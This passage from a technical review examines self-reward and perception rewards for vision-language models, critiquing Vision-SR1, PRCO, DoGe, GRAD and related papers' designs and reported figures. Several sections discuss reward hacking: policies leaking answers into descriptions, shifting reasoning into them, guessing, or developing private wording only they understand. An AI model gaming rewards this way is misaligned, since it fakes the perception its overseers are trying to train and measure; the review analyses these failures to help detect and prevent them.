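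Separate advantages help mainly when each is applied to different tokens. For the rollout with the slip, training could then raise the probability of the description and lower the probability of the faulty reasoning. If both advantages updated the same tokens with equal weight, they would add up to +1, 0, 0 and −1, as in the summed version. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation would change the balance between the rewards, but that is a different effect.

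The Vision-SR1 paper is unclear about which tokens each reward updates. The April 2026 version formally defines the visual tokens as those from the text-only pass, but its prose assigns the answer advantage to the description and the visual advantage to the answer tokens, which looks like a reversal. Another part of the paper implies that each reward reaches its own component, so the visual reward would update the description. Anyone reproducing the method should check which tokens the code updates.

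The method works as intended if the visual advantage updates the description. If it updates the text-only pass instead, it trains the model to answer from text, and the description improves only indirectly. This could encourage guessing. Suppose four descriptions all omit the heights of the bars, and the text-only passes guess 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the correct answer is 4, that guess gets a positive advantage and the others get a negative one, although none of them had any basis.

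PRCO, the method in *Seeing with You* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), avoids both the ambiguity and this problem. One policy plays two roles. As the Observer, it writes four captions for each question. As the Solver, it answers the question eight times from each caption. A caption's reward is the share of those answers that are correct, provided that the caption doesn't give the answer away. PRCO compares this reward with those of the other captions for the same question to calculate the caption's advantage, which it uses to update the caption's own tokens. It compares Solver answers only with others based on the same caption, so differences in caption quality don't affect the comparison.

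An ablation in Vision-SR1 gives a rough estimate of how much training the descriptions helps. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 42.45 on eight benchmarks before training, 48.19 after training on only the Solver's answers, and 49.63 when the descriptions were trained as well. Training the descriptions therefore added 1.4 points, and it added 1.0 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

The Solver works without the image for the first 40 of 200 training steps and with it after that. Miao and colleagues found that a Solver given the image early tends to ignore the caption. Skipping the text-only period lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 47.16, a larger drop than leaving the captions untrained caused. Practice in reasoning from text may therefore help by itself. If so, Vision-SR1 could raise benchmark scores even if its visual advantage never directly updates a description.

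The later steps of PRCO also differ from Vision-SR1 because the Solver can see the image. The reward then measures how much a caption helps the Solver read the image, rather than whether the caption is self-contained. Even an empty caption can earn a high reward if the Solver reads the image well.

### What comes from the model and what does not

In Vision-SR1, the policy both writes and reads the description, so the same description can earn a different reward as the policy changes during training. The accurate chart description might fail at first because the policy overlooks a bar when reading it, then pass once the policy reads more accurately. The reward therefore adapts to the policy, which Li and colleagues argue external signals cannot do.

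A fixed answer key determines whether each description passes, so every training question still needs a correct answer from outside the model. The introduction's claim that the method works "without external supervision" is therefore too strong. The method does not need external labels for the descriptions during reinforcement learning, but even this needs qualifying for the 3-billion-parameter policy, which was fine-tuned on example descriptions written by a larger model.

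When the same model writes and reads a description, it can also use a word in a way that other readers wouldn't understand. For example, it might write "tall" for every bar above 50 and interpret the word the same way when reading. The description would pass even though another reader couldn't use it to count those bars. This problem is hypothetical, and giving the descriptions to a different model would be a simple way to check for it.

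A separate reader would prevent the policy from developing such a code with itself. In *CapRL* (2025), a language model that can't process images answers multiple-choice questions from a caption, and its accuracy determines the captioner's reward. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video. Using several questions per image makes the test more demanding, since the caption has to support several answers. However, training then needs a second model, and a fixed reader shares the weaknesses of fixed judges. It would still be harder to exploit than a judge that rates the caption's overall quality, because flattering or verbose language doesn't help the reader choose the right option.

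### When the answer leaks into the description

The simplest description that lets the text-only pass answer correctly is the answer itself. If the policy writes "The answer is 4" where the description belongs, the text-only pass only has to copy it. The policy reads the question before it writes the description, and neither of the Vision-SR1 prompts for these two passes forbids stating the answer in the description.

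Leakage turns the visual reward into a second copy of the answer reward. If every description states the answer that the policy later gives, r_visual and r_ans are almost always equal. The total is then about 2r_ans, and training amounts to ordinary GRPO with a larger reward. Leakage doesn't reward wrong answers, because the leaked answer still has to match the key. But a policy that guesses 4 without looking at the bars, and writes 4 in both the description and the answer, gets the full 2 points if 4 is correct.

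In one run, Xia and colleagues observed the policy moving its reasoning into the description. Their "Hacking Sample" filter is meant to catch such cases by treating words such as "because" and "therefore" as signs of reasoning. A description that the filter rejects receives no reward.

The filter changes incentives only slightly, because the description is worth just 0.1. A rollout with a correct answer and the right format earns 2.1 if its description passes and 2.0 if the filter rejects it. Xia and colleagues suggest that their policy was cheating to gain more accuracy reward, which the filter does not affect. The same filter would have a stronger effect in Vision-SR1, where the visual reward is worth a full point, but the policy would also gain more by evading it.

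Miao and colleagues call the placement of answers in captions a "key failure mode" and use another language model to detect it. This checker receives the question and the caption. The caption's reward is

r_caption = (1 − l) × (share of Solver answers that are correct)

where l is 1 if the checker finds a leaked answer and 0 otherwise. A caption that leads to six correct answers out of eight earns 0.75 if it is clean and nothing if the checker flags it. The main ablations keep the checker in place throughout, so they do not show how often answers would leak without it or how many it misses. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that it may add noise and computing cost.

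Such a filter cannot always separate a description from a solution. If the question is what number appears on a road sign, every sufficient description contains the answer. If the question is how many bars in a chart are above 50, "four bars are above 50" both describes the chart and solves the problem. A strict filter would reject honest descriptions like these, while a lenient one would let the policy solve the problem first and present the solution as something it saw. The difficulty is smaller for questions that need several steps of reasoning, because the facts in the image are clearly different from the conclusion.

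### Describing the image before seeing the question

Another remedy is to hide the question from the model that writes the description. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) does this when a vision model writes captions for a separate reasoning model. According to the paper, a captioning model that sees the question may answer it directly, which could lead to reward hacking when the captions are scored.

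Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Decouple to Generalize*, built a full training method, DoGe, around a hidden question. Each round starts with two copies of the same model. The Thinker receives the context, such as a picture of a molecule, with the question and any direct clues to the answer removed, and writes an analysis. The Solver, which stays frozen during this stage, receives the context, the question and the analysis, and attempts to answer. The reward for an analysis is

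r_context = average over Solver answers of [correct + β × format]

where "correct" and "format" are each 0 or 1 and β is the weight of the format reward. For each analysis, the Solver produces four answers. If three are correct and all follow the format, the analysis earns 0.75 + β.

In the next stage, the trained Thinker is given the questions and learns through ordinary GRPO to answer them. The next round starts from the resulting model. Li, Sun and colleagues ran three rounds on questions about mathematics, chemistry and earth science. Other models had written most of these questions from images and data.

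Because the Thinker isn't given the question, it can't simply state the answer. It might still infer a likely question from the context and, for example, work out the only unmarked angle in a triangle. The disadvantage is that it has to select details without the question to guide it. A description of a six-bar chart can list every height, but a photograph of a street contains more facts than any description could cover, so an accurate description may leave out the one the question is about.

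DoGe also doesn't test whether an analysis is self-contained, because the Solver still sees the image. If the Solver gets three answers out of four right with an empty analysis, a useless analysis also earns 0.75 on average. A false statement doesn't lower the reward if the Solver checks the image and ignores the statement. A stricter test would hide the question from the writer of the description and the image from its reader, but it would also reject many good descriptions that happened to omit the relevant detail.

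The evidence that this stage helps is mixed. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model, with and without it.

| Round | With the Thinker stage | Ordinary GRPO only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 46.6 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 50.2 |

The only large difference is in round 2, when ordinary GRPO lost more than 3 points before recovering them in round 3. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that low-quality data may have led to reward hacking in that round, but unstable training could produce the same benchmark scores. They also report that the Thinker stage kept the policy's outputs more varied, and present this as evidence that the stage avoids reward hacking, although a policy with varied outputs can still exploit a reward.

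The comparison removes the whole Thinker stage, so it provides little evidence about the benefit of hiding the question. To measure that benefit, Li, Sun and colleagues would need to add a run in which the Thinker sees the question, then count how many analyses state the answer when the question is visible and when it is hidden.

### The cost of the text-only pass

The April 2026 version of Vision-SR1 reports 10.5 hours for ordinary training and 13 hours with the self-reward, an increase of 24 per cent. In their text, Li and colleagues give the increase as 10–15 per cent in one place and roughly 20 per cent in another. They might have reached the higher figure by dividing the extra 2.5 hours by 13, which gives 19 per cent, but the lower figure does not fit the reported hours.

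The text-only pass needs fairly little computing time and memory because it processes no image tokens and requires no second model. It adds only one extra answer per description. PRCO, by comparison, generates 32 Solver answers for each training question, in addition to the four captions and the checks for leaked answers. More answers make the reward less noisy, so part of Vision-SR1's saving in computing time comes from using a less reliable reward.

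The training hours do not include the compute needed to run the finished model. That model no longer needs the text-only pass, but it still writes a description before it reasons, which makes every response longer. Li and colleagues suggest that future versions could save tokens by replacing the written description with internal representations. That would make the descriptions harder for people to check.

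## What the tests of Vision-SR1 show

Vision-SR1 scores slightly higher on average than the same models trained only for correct answers. It is less clear whether the gain comes from better perception, which the visual reward is meant to improve. Li and colleagues tested this mainly with benchmark averages and a measure of shortcuts. Another group has since rerun the method on newer models.

### Averages against training on answers alone

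Vision-R1, an earlier method that rewards only the answer and the format, is the fairest baseline because Li and colleagues retrained it on the same 47,000 questions as Vision-SR1. The table shows the averages, in per cent, from the April 2026 version of the paper. MiMo-VL-7B is a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

| Model | Answers only | Vision-SR1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.1 | 48.8 | 1.7 |
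| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7 | 52.2 | 1.5 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 46.0 | 49.5 | 3.5 |

In the text, Li and colleagues make the 7B gain look larger by comparing Vision-SR1's scores on MMMU-Pro and MMMU, two tests of college-level knowledge, with baseline scores of 34.9 and 42.8. They attribute those baseline scores to the fair comparison run, but the scores belong to the original Vision-R1 model, whose developers trained it only on mathematics. The 2025 text used the retrained baseline, and the gaps were much smaller, at 49.1 against 47.7 on MMMU-Pro and 57.2 against 54.8 on MMMU.

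Most of the improvement over the original models came from fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. In the 2025 results, fine-tuning on 9,000 examples raised the average score across eight benchmarks from 40.8 to 50.8 for the 3B model and from 45.8 to 55.1 for the 7B model. Vision-SR1's reinforcement learning then added 2.1 and 3.7 points. Much of the gain from fine-tuning probably came from learning the answer format. The original 3B model scored 25.5 per cent on MMMU, about what guessing among four options would give, and 49.4 per cent after fine-tuning. The 9,000 examples are unlikely to have taught it enough science and history to explain that increase.

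Li and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so a gain of 1.5 points could partly reflect chance variation in a single training run. The improvement in all three models makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Removing the self-reward

Unlike the baseline, Vision-SR1 also instructs the model to write a description before reasoning. To isolate the effect of the self-reward, Li and colleagues trained a control that still writes descriptions but gets no reward for them. In the 2025 results, the average was 52.9 with the self-reward and 51.5 without it at 3B, and 58.8 and 57.7 at 7B. In the 2026 results, the averages were 48.8 and 47.6 at 3B, and 52.2 and 50.3 at 7B. The 2026 control also drops the separate treatment of the two rewards, so the comparison can't show how much the separate treatment contributed.

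The 3B results probably reflect the older, summed reward, not the newer one. On five of the seven benchmarks, the 3B scores in 2026 are identical to those from 2025, both with and without the self-reward, and only the two mathematics scores changed. Li and colleagues therefore seem to have reused the 2025 models.

At 7B, most of the 2026 gap comes from VisNumBench, a test of judging numbers and quantities in images, where the scores are 43.5 with the self-reward and 35.7 without. The average gap on the other six benchmarks is 0.8 points. In 2025, the VisNumBench gap was 1.2 points. Three of the control's scores, including the 35.7, are identical to those the 2025 paper gives for the 7B model after supervised fine-tuning alone. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. If it is an error, part of the 2026 gap is between Vision-SR1 and a model that had no reinforcement learning.

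HallusionBench is the most relevant of the seven benchmarks because it includes altered images. In 2026, the self-reward added 2.5 points on this benchmark at 3B and 1.1 at 7B. With 1,129 questions, the margin of error for these differences could be nearly 4 points. The 3B model scored 68.1 after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, and 68.3 with Vision-SR1. Training for answers alone lowered the score to 67.4. At this size, the visual reward may have prevented a small loss rather than improved the model's visual perception.

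The self-reward also improved performance on questions without images. Li and colleagues (2025) tested their models on four text-only benchmarks, two of mathematics and two of general knowledge. Vision-SR1 scored higher on average than the retrained Vision-R1, by about 1.0 point at 3B and 1.8 points at 7B. The gains on the visual benchmarks were 2.3 points at 3B and 1.4 points at 7B, so at 7B the method helped at least as much without images as with them.

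This fits an explanation that also came up with PRCO, where practice in reasoning from text seemed to help by itself. Li and colleagues also suggest that the self-reward implicitly trains text-only reasoning. That may be a useful side effect, but it makes it harder to attribute a higher benchmark average to better perception.

### The Language Shortcut Rate

Li and colleagues introduced the Language Shortcut Rate (LSR) to measure how often a model gets the right answer after writing an inadequate description. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the question and the description, but not the image, and tries to answer. The rate is

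LSR = (questions that the model answers correctly but Gemini does not) / (all questions)

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and Gemini fails on the descriptions for 9 of those 60, the LSR is 9 per cent.

The measure depends heavily on Gemini, the outside judge. Like the text-only pass in training, Gemini can accept an empty description because it guessed the answer, or reject an accurate one because it made a reasoning error. Li and colleagues found the highest rates in visual mathematics and asked whether training on such data teaches models to guess. Hard problems would also produce high rates, because Gemini will sometimes fail to solve them even from a good description.

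A failed description also does not show that the model took a shortcut. The model still has the image while it reasons, so it can write a vague description, then look at the bars again and count them correctly. A description can also pass even if the model did take a shortcut, because Gemini can copy an answer that leaks into the description. Li and colleagues write that a rate of 0 means that every correct answer is supported by a correct description, but a policy that always leaked its guesses into the description would also score 0.

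Vision-SR1 trains a model to write descriptions that lead a text-only reader to the right answer, and the LSR tests almost the same property with a different reader. Training should therefore lower the LSR even if it doesn't make the descriptions more truthful. The published averages do fall, but several don't match the entries they should summarise. The recalculated figures in the table below are simple averages of the printed entries and don't appear in the paper.

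| Version and model | With self-reward: printed | With self-reward: recalculated | Without: printed | Without: recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 3B | 5.6 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| 2025, 7B | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| 2026, 3B | 9.4 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| 2026, 7B | 9.8 | 8.73 | 10.1 | 8.74 |

The two-point improvement at 3B in 2025 and the improvement at 7B in 2026 both disappear. A reduction of about 0.7 points remains at 3B in 2026.

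The 7B model's improvement in 2025 comes from one benchmark, MathVerse, where the rate fell from 15.5 to 4.7 per cent. The entries for two other benchmarks are between 0.07 and 0.10, while the rest are between 4.2 and 15.5, so Li and colleagues probably entered those two benchmarks' rates as fractions instead of percentages. If these are converted to percentages, the average rate across the seven benchmarks other than MathVerse is 9.1 per cent both with and without the self-reward.

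So the LSR offers little evidence that Vision-SR1 reduces shortcuts, but it does offer some evidence against private codes. If the policy had learned to write descriptions that only it could interpret, Gemini should have failed more often on the self-rewarded policy's descriptions, and on average it did not.

### Why a higher score need not mean better perception

Ye and colleagues show that benchmark gains can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, one of the 24 datasets behind Vision-SR1's questions, using either the real images or a plain grey canvas in place of each one. They then tested the model with real images. Training on real images raised accuracy by 23.8 points from 17.5 per cent, while training on grey canvases raised it by 12.5 points, about half as much. These figures are averages of three runs per condition. At 7B, grey training achieved 78 per cent of the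 gain from real images, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 64 to 92.

The models trained on grey canvases did use the images at test time. Most of the gain disappeared when Ye and colleagues removed the test images. Training apparently taught the models to make better use of visual information they could already extract, perhaps through better reasoning or more reliable answer formats.

Separate tests support this reading. On plots where an arrow marks the relevant point, real-image training improved accuracy on matched pairs by 14.3 percentage points and grey-image training by 13.8. On plots where the model must find a named point itself, real-image training improved accuracy by 1.8 percentage points and grey-image training lowered it by 2.8. Vision-SR1's extra point or two could also come from better use of the perception it started with. Running Vision-SR1 and its control on such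 pairs would test this much better than another benchmark average.

*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of this imbalance using two tasks in which a program can check perception exactly. In one, the model reads a Sudoku grid from an image and solves it. In the other, it lists the connections in a drawn graph and colours the nodes so that connected nodes have different colours. The model first writes down what it sees, then reasons. To measure reasoning separately, Wu and colleagues replace the model's transcription with the correct one and have the model reason again.

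Reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than perception on both tasks when used to train Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B. One possible cause was the short length of the transcription, which made up only 2.2 per cent of the tokens in fine-tuning examples for the graph task, for instance. Giving the transcription more weight raised overall accuracy during supervised fine-tuning but lowered perception accuracy during reinforcement learning. In the one setting with reported figures, perception accuracy fell from 22.6 to 15.4 per cent with the mildest reweighting and to 2.2 per cent with the strongest.

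Wu and colleagues instead blame the outcome reward, which correlated more strongly with correct reasoning (0.65 to 1.00 across the four combinations of model and task) than with correct perception (0.34 to 0.43). A model that reads the grid perfectly gets no reward if it then makes a mistake in solving the puzzle, so the reward often fails to reinforce accurate reading.

These correlations are not quite a fair comparison. For this calculation, reasoning counts as correct if it fits the model's own transcription. A misread Sudoku grid often has no valid solution, so correct reasoning partly depends on reading the grid correctly.

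The experiment that changes the reward is more convincing. Wu and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with

R = α × perception + (1 − α) × outcome

where both terms are 0 or 1 and α sets the weight on perception. Overall accuracy rose by up to 6.0 points over standard training, and in most settings the best α was above zero. More weight on perception improved perception at the expense of reasoning, so the developer has to find a balance.

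Those gains came from a perception reward that was always right. Wu and colleagues also tested substitutes that don't need the correct transcription, such as scores from a stronger model, and the best one added 2.2 points. Substitutes that correlated more closely with true perception worked better. On three benchmarks of real images, perception rewards added at most 1.3 points, close to what Vision-SR1 gained.

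Vision-SR1's reward is also a substitute of this kind, and Li and colleagues never measured how well it correlates with the accuracy of the descriptions, which would be easy to do on Wu and colleagues' tasks. On Sudoku, I expect few false descriptions would pass, because a misread grid rarely leads to the right solution, but many perfect descriptions would fail because the model couldn't solve the puzzle. Bar charts would produce the opposite pattern, since a false description can easily contain the right count.

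### Sorting errors by what would fix them

Ordinary benchmark questions have no complete, correct transcription to compare with. *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA), which estimates how many of a model's errors would be corrected by better perception and how many by better reasoning.

PARA starts with the questions a model gets wrong. To test perception, a stronger model describes the image in detail without seeing the question. The original model then tries the question again with this description, once with the image and once without it. If either attempt succeeds, PARA counts the error as recoverable through perception. To test reasoning, the original model writes the description, and the stronger model answers from it. A correct answer counts only if the stronger model can also answer from the image,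 which excludes questions too hard for it.

Yang and colleagues used two stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. An error counts as recoverable if the test succeeds with either of them. The two main measures are

perceptual headroom = errors recovered by better perception / all errors

reasoning headroom = errors recovered by better reasoning / all errors

Suppose a model gets 40 questions wrong. Better descriptions fix 20 of them and a better reasoner fixes 16, with 8 in both groups. The perceptual headroom is 20/40, or 0.5, and the reasoning headroom is 16/40, or 0.4. Of the 28 errors fixed by at least one of these changes, the better reasoner fixes 16, or 57 per cent, which Yang and colleagues call the reasoning bottleneck index.

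They measured Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-4B, Llama-4-Scout-17B and Gemma-3-27B on 200 questions from each of 17 benchmarks. Average perceptual headroom was between 0.43 and 0.48, and average reasoning headroom between 0.33 and 0.43. The errors models made on a benchmark sometimes didn't match its reputation. MathVista is supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but for all four models, better descriptions fixed more of the errors than better reasoning did. On the general benchmark MME, better reasoning helped Qwen3-VL-2B more (0.70 against 0.55), while better perception helped Gemma-3-27B more (0.79 against 0.51).

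### How far to trust the diagnosis

PARA assumes that a written description preserves what a model perceives. Yang and colleagues checked this by having each model answer from its own description instead of the image. Average accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points, and accuracy with descriptions closely followed accuracy with images across benchmarks (R² = 0.97).

That correlation is reassuring about averages, but less so about individual errors. An easy benchmark will be easy under both conditions, which produces a strong correlation even if the model gets different questions wrong under each. Some questions can also be answered without the image or a description. Yang and colleagues could have measured how many by asking the questions with no visual information.

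A description written without the question can also leave out what the question is about. If a model detects a clock in a street scene but its description omits it, the stronger model can't answer a question about the time, and PARA would miss a reasoning error. Such omissions matter less for perception because the original model gets one attempt with both the description and the image.

The stronger model's description may also do part of the reasoning. One question asks for real GDP in short-run equilibrium, the point where two lines on a graph cross. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 500. GPT-5.6-Luna's description gave the coordinates of several points and listed one, at about (400, 600), for both lines. With that description, Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 400. The original error may well have been a misreading, but identifying the crossing point is also part of solving the problem.

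The design also gives perception more chances to succeed. The original model gets up to four attempts with two descriptions, each tried with and without the image, while the reasoning test allows only two attempts. On a question with four options, four independent random guesses would include the right answer 68 per cent of the time, and two would include it 44 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent guesses, so the bias is probably smaller than this, but it could still explain why perceptual headroom is higher on average for every model. A control in which the model retries each question with an irrelevant description would show how many errors disappear by chance.

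Finally, some of the fractions are calculated from very few errors. Qwen3-VL-4B answers about 92 per cent of questions correctly on the full version of ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science. A sample of 200 questions would contain around 17 errors, so each error changes the headroom by about 6 percentage points.

### Smaller gains where perception is the problem

Yang and colleagues compared each model's headroom before reinforcement learning with its relative improvement afterwards. They report that gains were smaller where perceptual headroom was higher, and larger where the reasoning bottleneck index was higher. Both trends held for two training algorithms and two model sizes. They conclude that current reinforcement learning is better at correcting reasoning errors than perceptual errors.

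The paper lists scores before and after GRPO for seven benchmarks. The gains below are percentages of the original score.

| Benchmark | 2B: perceptual headroom | 2B: gain | 4B: perceptual headroom | 4B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Vision | 0.22 | +34 | 0.32 | +22 |
| MMMU | 0.41 | +5 | 0.46 | +3 |
| PerceptionBench | 0.43 | −6 | 0.42 | +4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.46 | +11 | 0.43 | +6 |
| VisNumBench | 0.54 | +1 | 0.54 | +5 |
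| MME | 0.55 | +8 | 0.38 | 0 |
| ScienceQA | 0.73 | +2 | 0.70 | +2 |

The correlation between headroom and gain is −0.65 at 2B and −0.48 at 4B, which agrees with the reported trend. (Yang and colleagues don't report these correlations, which are calculated from their tables.) But without MATH-Vision, both correlations are close to zero. MATH-Vision stands out partly because its original scores were so low. At 2B, a rise from 13.5 to 18.1 per cent counts as a gain of 34 per cent. A relative gain of that size was impossible on ScienceQA, where the model started at 86.1 per cent.

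The trend for reasoning is also uneven. The reasoning bottleneck index has a correlation of 0.42 with the GRPO gain at 2B but only 0.01 at 4B, so Wu and colleagues' controlled tasks are better evidence that reinforcement learning favours reasoning. PARA's main contribution is showing that the cause of errors varies with both the model and the benchmark.

### A heavier perception reward

If Vision-SR1's visual reward improves perception, giving it more weight should help most on benchmarks with high perceptual headroom, where many errors are perceptual. Yang and colleagues plotted the gains against this headroom for several reward weights. Increasing the weight did not systematically produce larger gains where the headroom was higher.

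This counts against the visual reward, but not decisively. The perceptual headroom shows that a much stronger model could have supplied the missing information, but a model with 2 or 4 billion parameters may not be able to learn to extract it from 47,000 questions. A heavier visual reward also reduces the influence of the answer reward, and Wu and colleagues found that even a perfect perception reward has an optimal weight.

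Yang and colleagues' main results are more favourable to Vision-SR1. They trained every method on Vision-SR1's dataset and used newer models than Li and colleagues did. The table gives average scores on the seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 54.6 |
| GRPO | 46.5 | 57.0 |
| OPAD | 46.1 | 57.3 |
| VPPO | 47.3 | 57.5 |
| Vision-SR1 | 47.9 | 58.2 |
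| GRAD | 49.4 | 59.5 |

(VPPO concentrates updates on tokens that depend on the image. OPAD and GRAD, explained below, train the model's attention.)

Vision-SR1 beat GRPO by a little over a point at both 2B and 4B, much like the original 7B result. This is a useful replication by a different group, although it again rests on one run per model. The gains were largest on tests that emphasise perception. On PerceptionBench, which tests fine visual details, Vision-SR1 scored 2.4 points above GRPO at 2B and 3.4 at 4B. On VisNumBench, it scored 5.8 and 1.6 points higher. On MMMU, which depends more on knowledge and reasoning, it scored 0.8 and 1.5 points lower.

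A working perception reward should produce that pattern. I think it is better evidence for Vision-SR1 than anything in the original paper, because an unrelated group obtained it on a benchmark built to test perception. It doesn't show whether the descriptions are true, since PerceptionBench scores only answers. It is also compatible with the result for heavier rewards, because the visual reward may help at a modest weight and add nothing more at a higher one.

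### Training attention directly

Yang and colleagues have an explanation for the limits of perception rewards. When a model generates token t, its attention assigns a weight a_{t,j} to each image token j. The image's contribution to that step is

h_t = Σ_j a_{t,j} v_j

where v_j is the information that image token j carries. A reward changes the probabilities of output tokens, and the resulting update reaches the attention weights only by working backwards through the rest of the network. Nothing in the reward specifies which part of the image the model should have attended to. Vision-SR1 changes the size of the reward and VPPO changes how it is spread over tokens, but both affect attention by this indirect route.

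The description is correct, but it doesn't explain the imbalance between reasoning and perception, because reinforcement learning reaches the parts of the network that support reasoning by the same indirect route, and reasoning improves. An indirect signal can be strong if it is accurate. The weak link between outcome and perception that Wu and colleagues measured seems a more likely cause.

OPAD (On-Policy Attention Distillation) adds a term to the training objective that preserves the attention patterns of successful rollouts and pushes the policy away from those of unsuccessful ones. As Yang and colleagues increased the term's strength, the gains depended less on perceptual headroom. But the average scores were close to GRPO's, and at 2B, OPAD did worse than GRPO on both MATH-Vision and PerceptionBench. The weaker dependence on headroom is not an improvement if it comes from smaller gains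 on reasoning tasks.

Yang and colleagues argue that OPAD penalises good perception when a rollout looks in the right place but reasons badly. Their own method, Group-Relative Attention Distillation (GRAD), never pushes attention away from a pattern. In each group, it takes the rollout with the highest reward as a model for the others, choosing the shortest if several are tied. Every rollout with a negative advantage then learns to spread its attention over the image more like that one. The added loss is

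L_GRAD = average of max(−A_i, 0) × D(p_i, p_best)

where A_i is the advantage of rollout i and p_i is the distribution of its attention over the image tokens. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the two wrong rollouts have advantages of −1 and copy the shorter of the two right ones.

GRAD needs no perception labels or second model, but it does use the answer key to choose which rollout to copy. It had the highest average at both model sizes, and adding it to Vision-SR1 at 2B raised the average by 2.1 points, with gains on all seven benchmarks. But at 4B, Vision-SR1 had the best PerceptionBench score, 29.1 against GRAD's 27.9.

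GRAD inherits a weakness of outcome rewards, which give a lucky guess as much credit as a careful reading. The guess is probably shorter, so GRAD would train the policy to shift the attention of failed rollouts towards that of the guess. GRAD also can't increase a policy's total attention to the image. It rescales the attention over image tokens to add up to 1 before comparing rollouts, so a rollout with 1 per cent of its attention on the image can match one with 30 per cent.

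Yang and colleagues present falling perceptual headroom as evidence that GRAD improves perception. With Qwen3-VL-4B, headroom fell on five of seven benchmarks after GRAD and on two after GRPO. But headroom is the share of remaining errors that are recoverable through perception, so it also changes when reasoning improves. If 20 of 40 errors are recoverable this way and training fixes 10 of the others, headroom rises from 0.50 to 0.67 with no change in perception. The number of perceptual errors among all questions would be a better measure.

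The results are also sensitive to settings, and every run used the same random seed. Applying GRAD to the last four layers of the network instead of only the last one lowered the 2B average from 49.4 to 46.5, the same as plain GRPO. Changing the strength of the added loss from 1.0 lowered the average to 47.9 at 0.2 and to 47.0 at 5.0. The row for a strength of 0.2 has five of the same seven scores as the row for an experiment in which GRAD compares attention over text as well as image tokens. Two separate training runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so one of the rows may contain an error.

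## Rewards from the model's own scores and votes

Vision-SR1 and GRAD still need a correct answer for every training question. Images without questions or answers are much easier to collect, so several groups have tried rewards that need no correct answers. These rewards can be based on the model's own judgment of its outputs, the probability it assigns to them, or how often its answers agree when it answers the same question several times. However, a model can give the same answer every time, with high probability, and still be wrong.

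### Models that judge their own outputs

The idea became popular with text models. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by human ability, and that it can't improve once developers freeze it. They had Meta's language model Llama 2 70B write candidate responses to instructions and score them itself. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) prints a judging prompt of this kind, which awards up to five points. The first three are for relevance, for addressing a substantial part of the question, and for answering its basic elements usefully.

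The scores determine which response in each pair is preferred and which is rejected. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. After three rounds, Yuan and colleagues' model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. They also report that the model became a better judge. Mathematics was a weak point, according to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole responses.

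Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, adapted the idea to images. Their concern was that a VLM that neglects the image when it writes will also neglect it when it judges. In their method, the model builds each response one sentence at a time and proposes several candidates for the next sentence. Each candidate s receives the score

R(s) = λ R_I(s) + (1 − λ) R_T(s)

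R_T is the probability the model assigns to the sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. R_I measures how well the sentence matches the image:

R_I(s) = max(100 × cos(image, sentence), 0)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors from CLIP, a separate model that represents images and texts in the same space. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 0.9. The search continues from the highest- and lowest-scoring sentences, and each response's total is the sum of its sentence scores. The responses with the highest and lowest totals form a pair for DPO. The method needs no answer key, but most of the weight in its scores goes to CLIP, an external model that stays fixed.

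They trained LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, on about 13,000 images and prompts. After three rounds, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's captions that mentioned an object missing from the image fell from 48.8 to 21.0 per cent. Its average score on 12 benchmarks, rescaled to 100, rose from 66.6 to 72.1. A version without CLIP's image-text term, in which LLaVA chose the better of two responses, cut the share of such captions to 24.0 per cent and raised the average to 70.3, about two thirds of the full gain.

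In an ablation, CLIP had a larger role. The 7B average was 68.5 with only R_T, 67.5 with only R_I and 72.4 with both. At 13B, where the model started at 68.1, the scores were 68.1, 69.2 and 72.0. The 7B score of 72.4 matches the results after five rounds, while the 13B score of 72.0 matches those after three. These results are hard to reconcile with the printed formula. With λ at 0.9, R_T can add at most 0.1 to a sentence's score, while a difference of only 0.01 in cosine similarity adds 0.9. R_T should therefore almost never affect the choice, yet removing it lowered the 7B average by nearly 5 points. The rewards that Zhou and colleagues report are around 0.5, so their code probably scales the two terms differently from the formula.

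Longer training did no visible damage. The 7B model's average score was 71.0 after the first round and rose to 71.7, 72.1, 72.2 and 72.4 over the next four. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with training on preferences from people and from stronger models, but not with training on an answer key.

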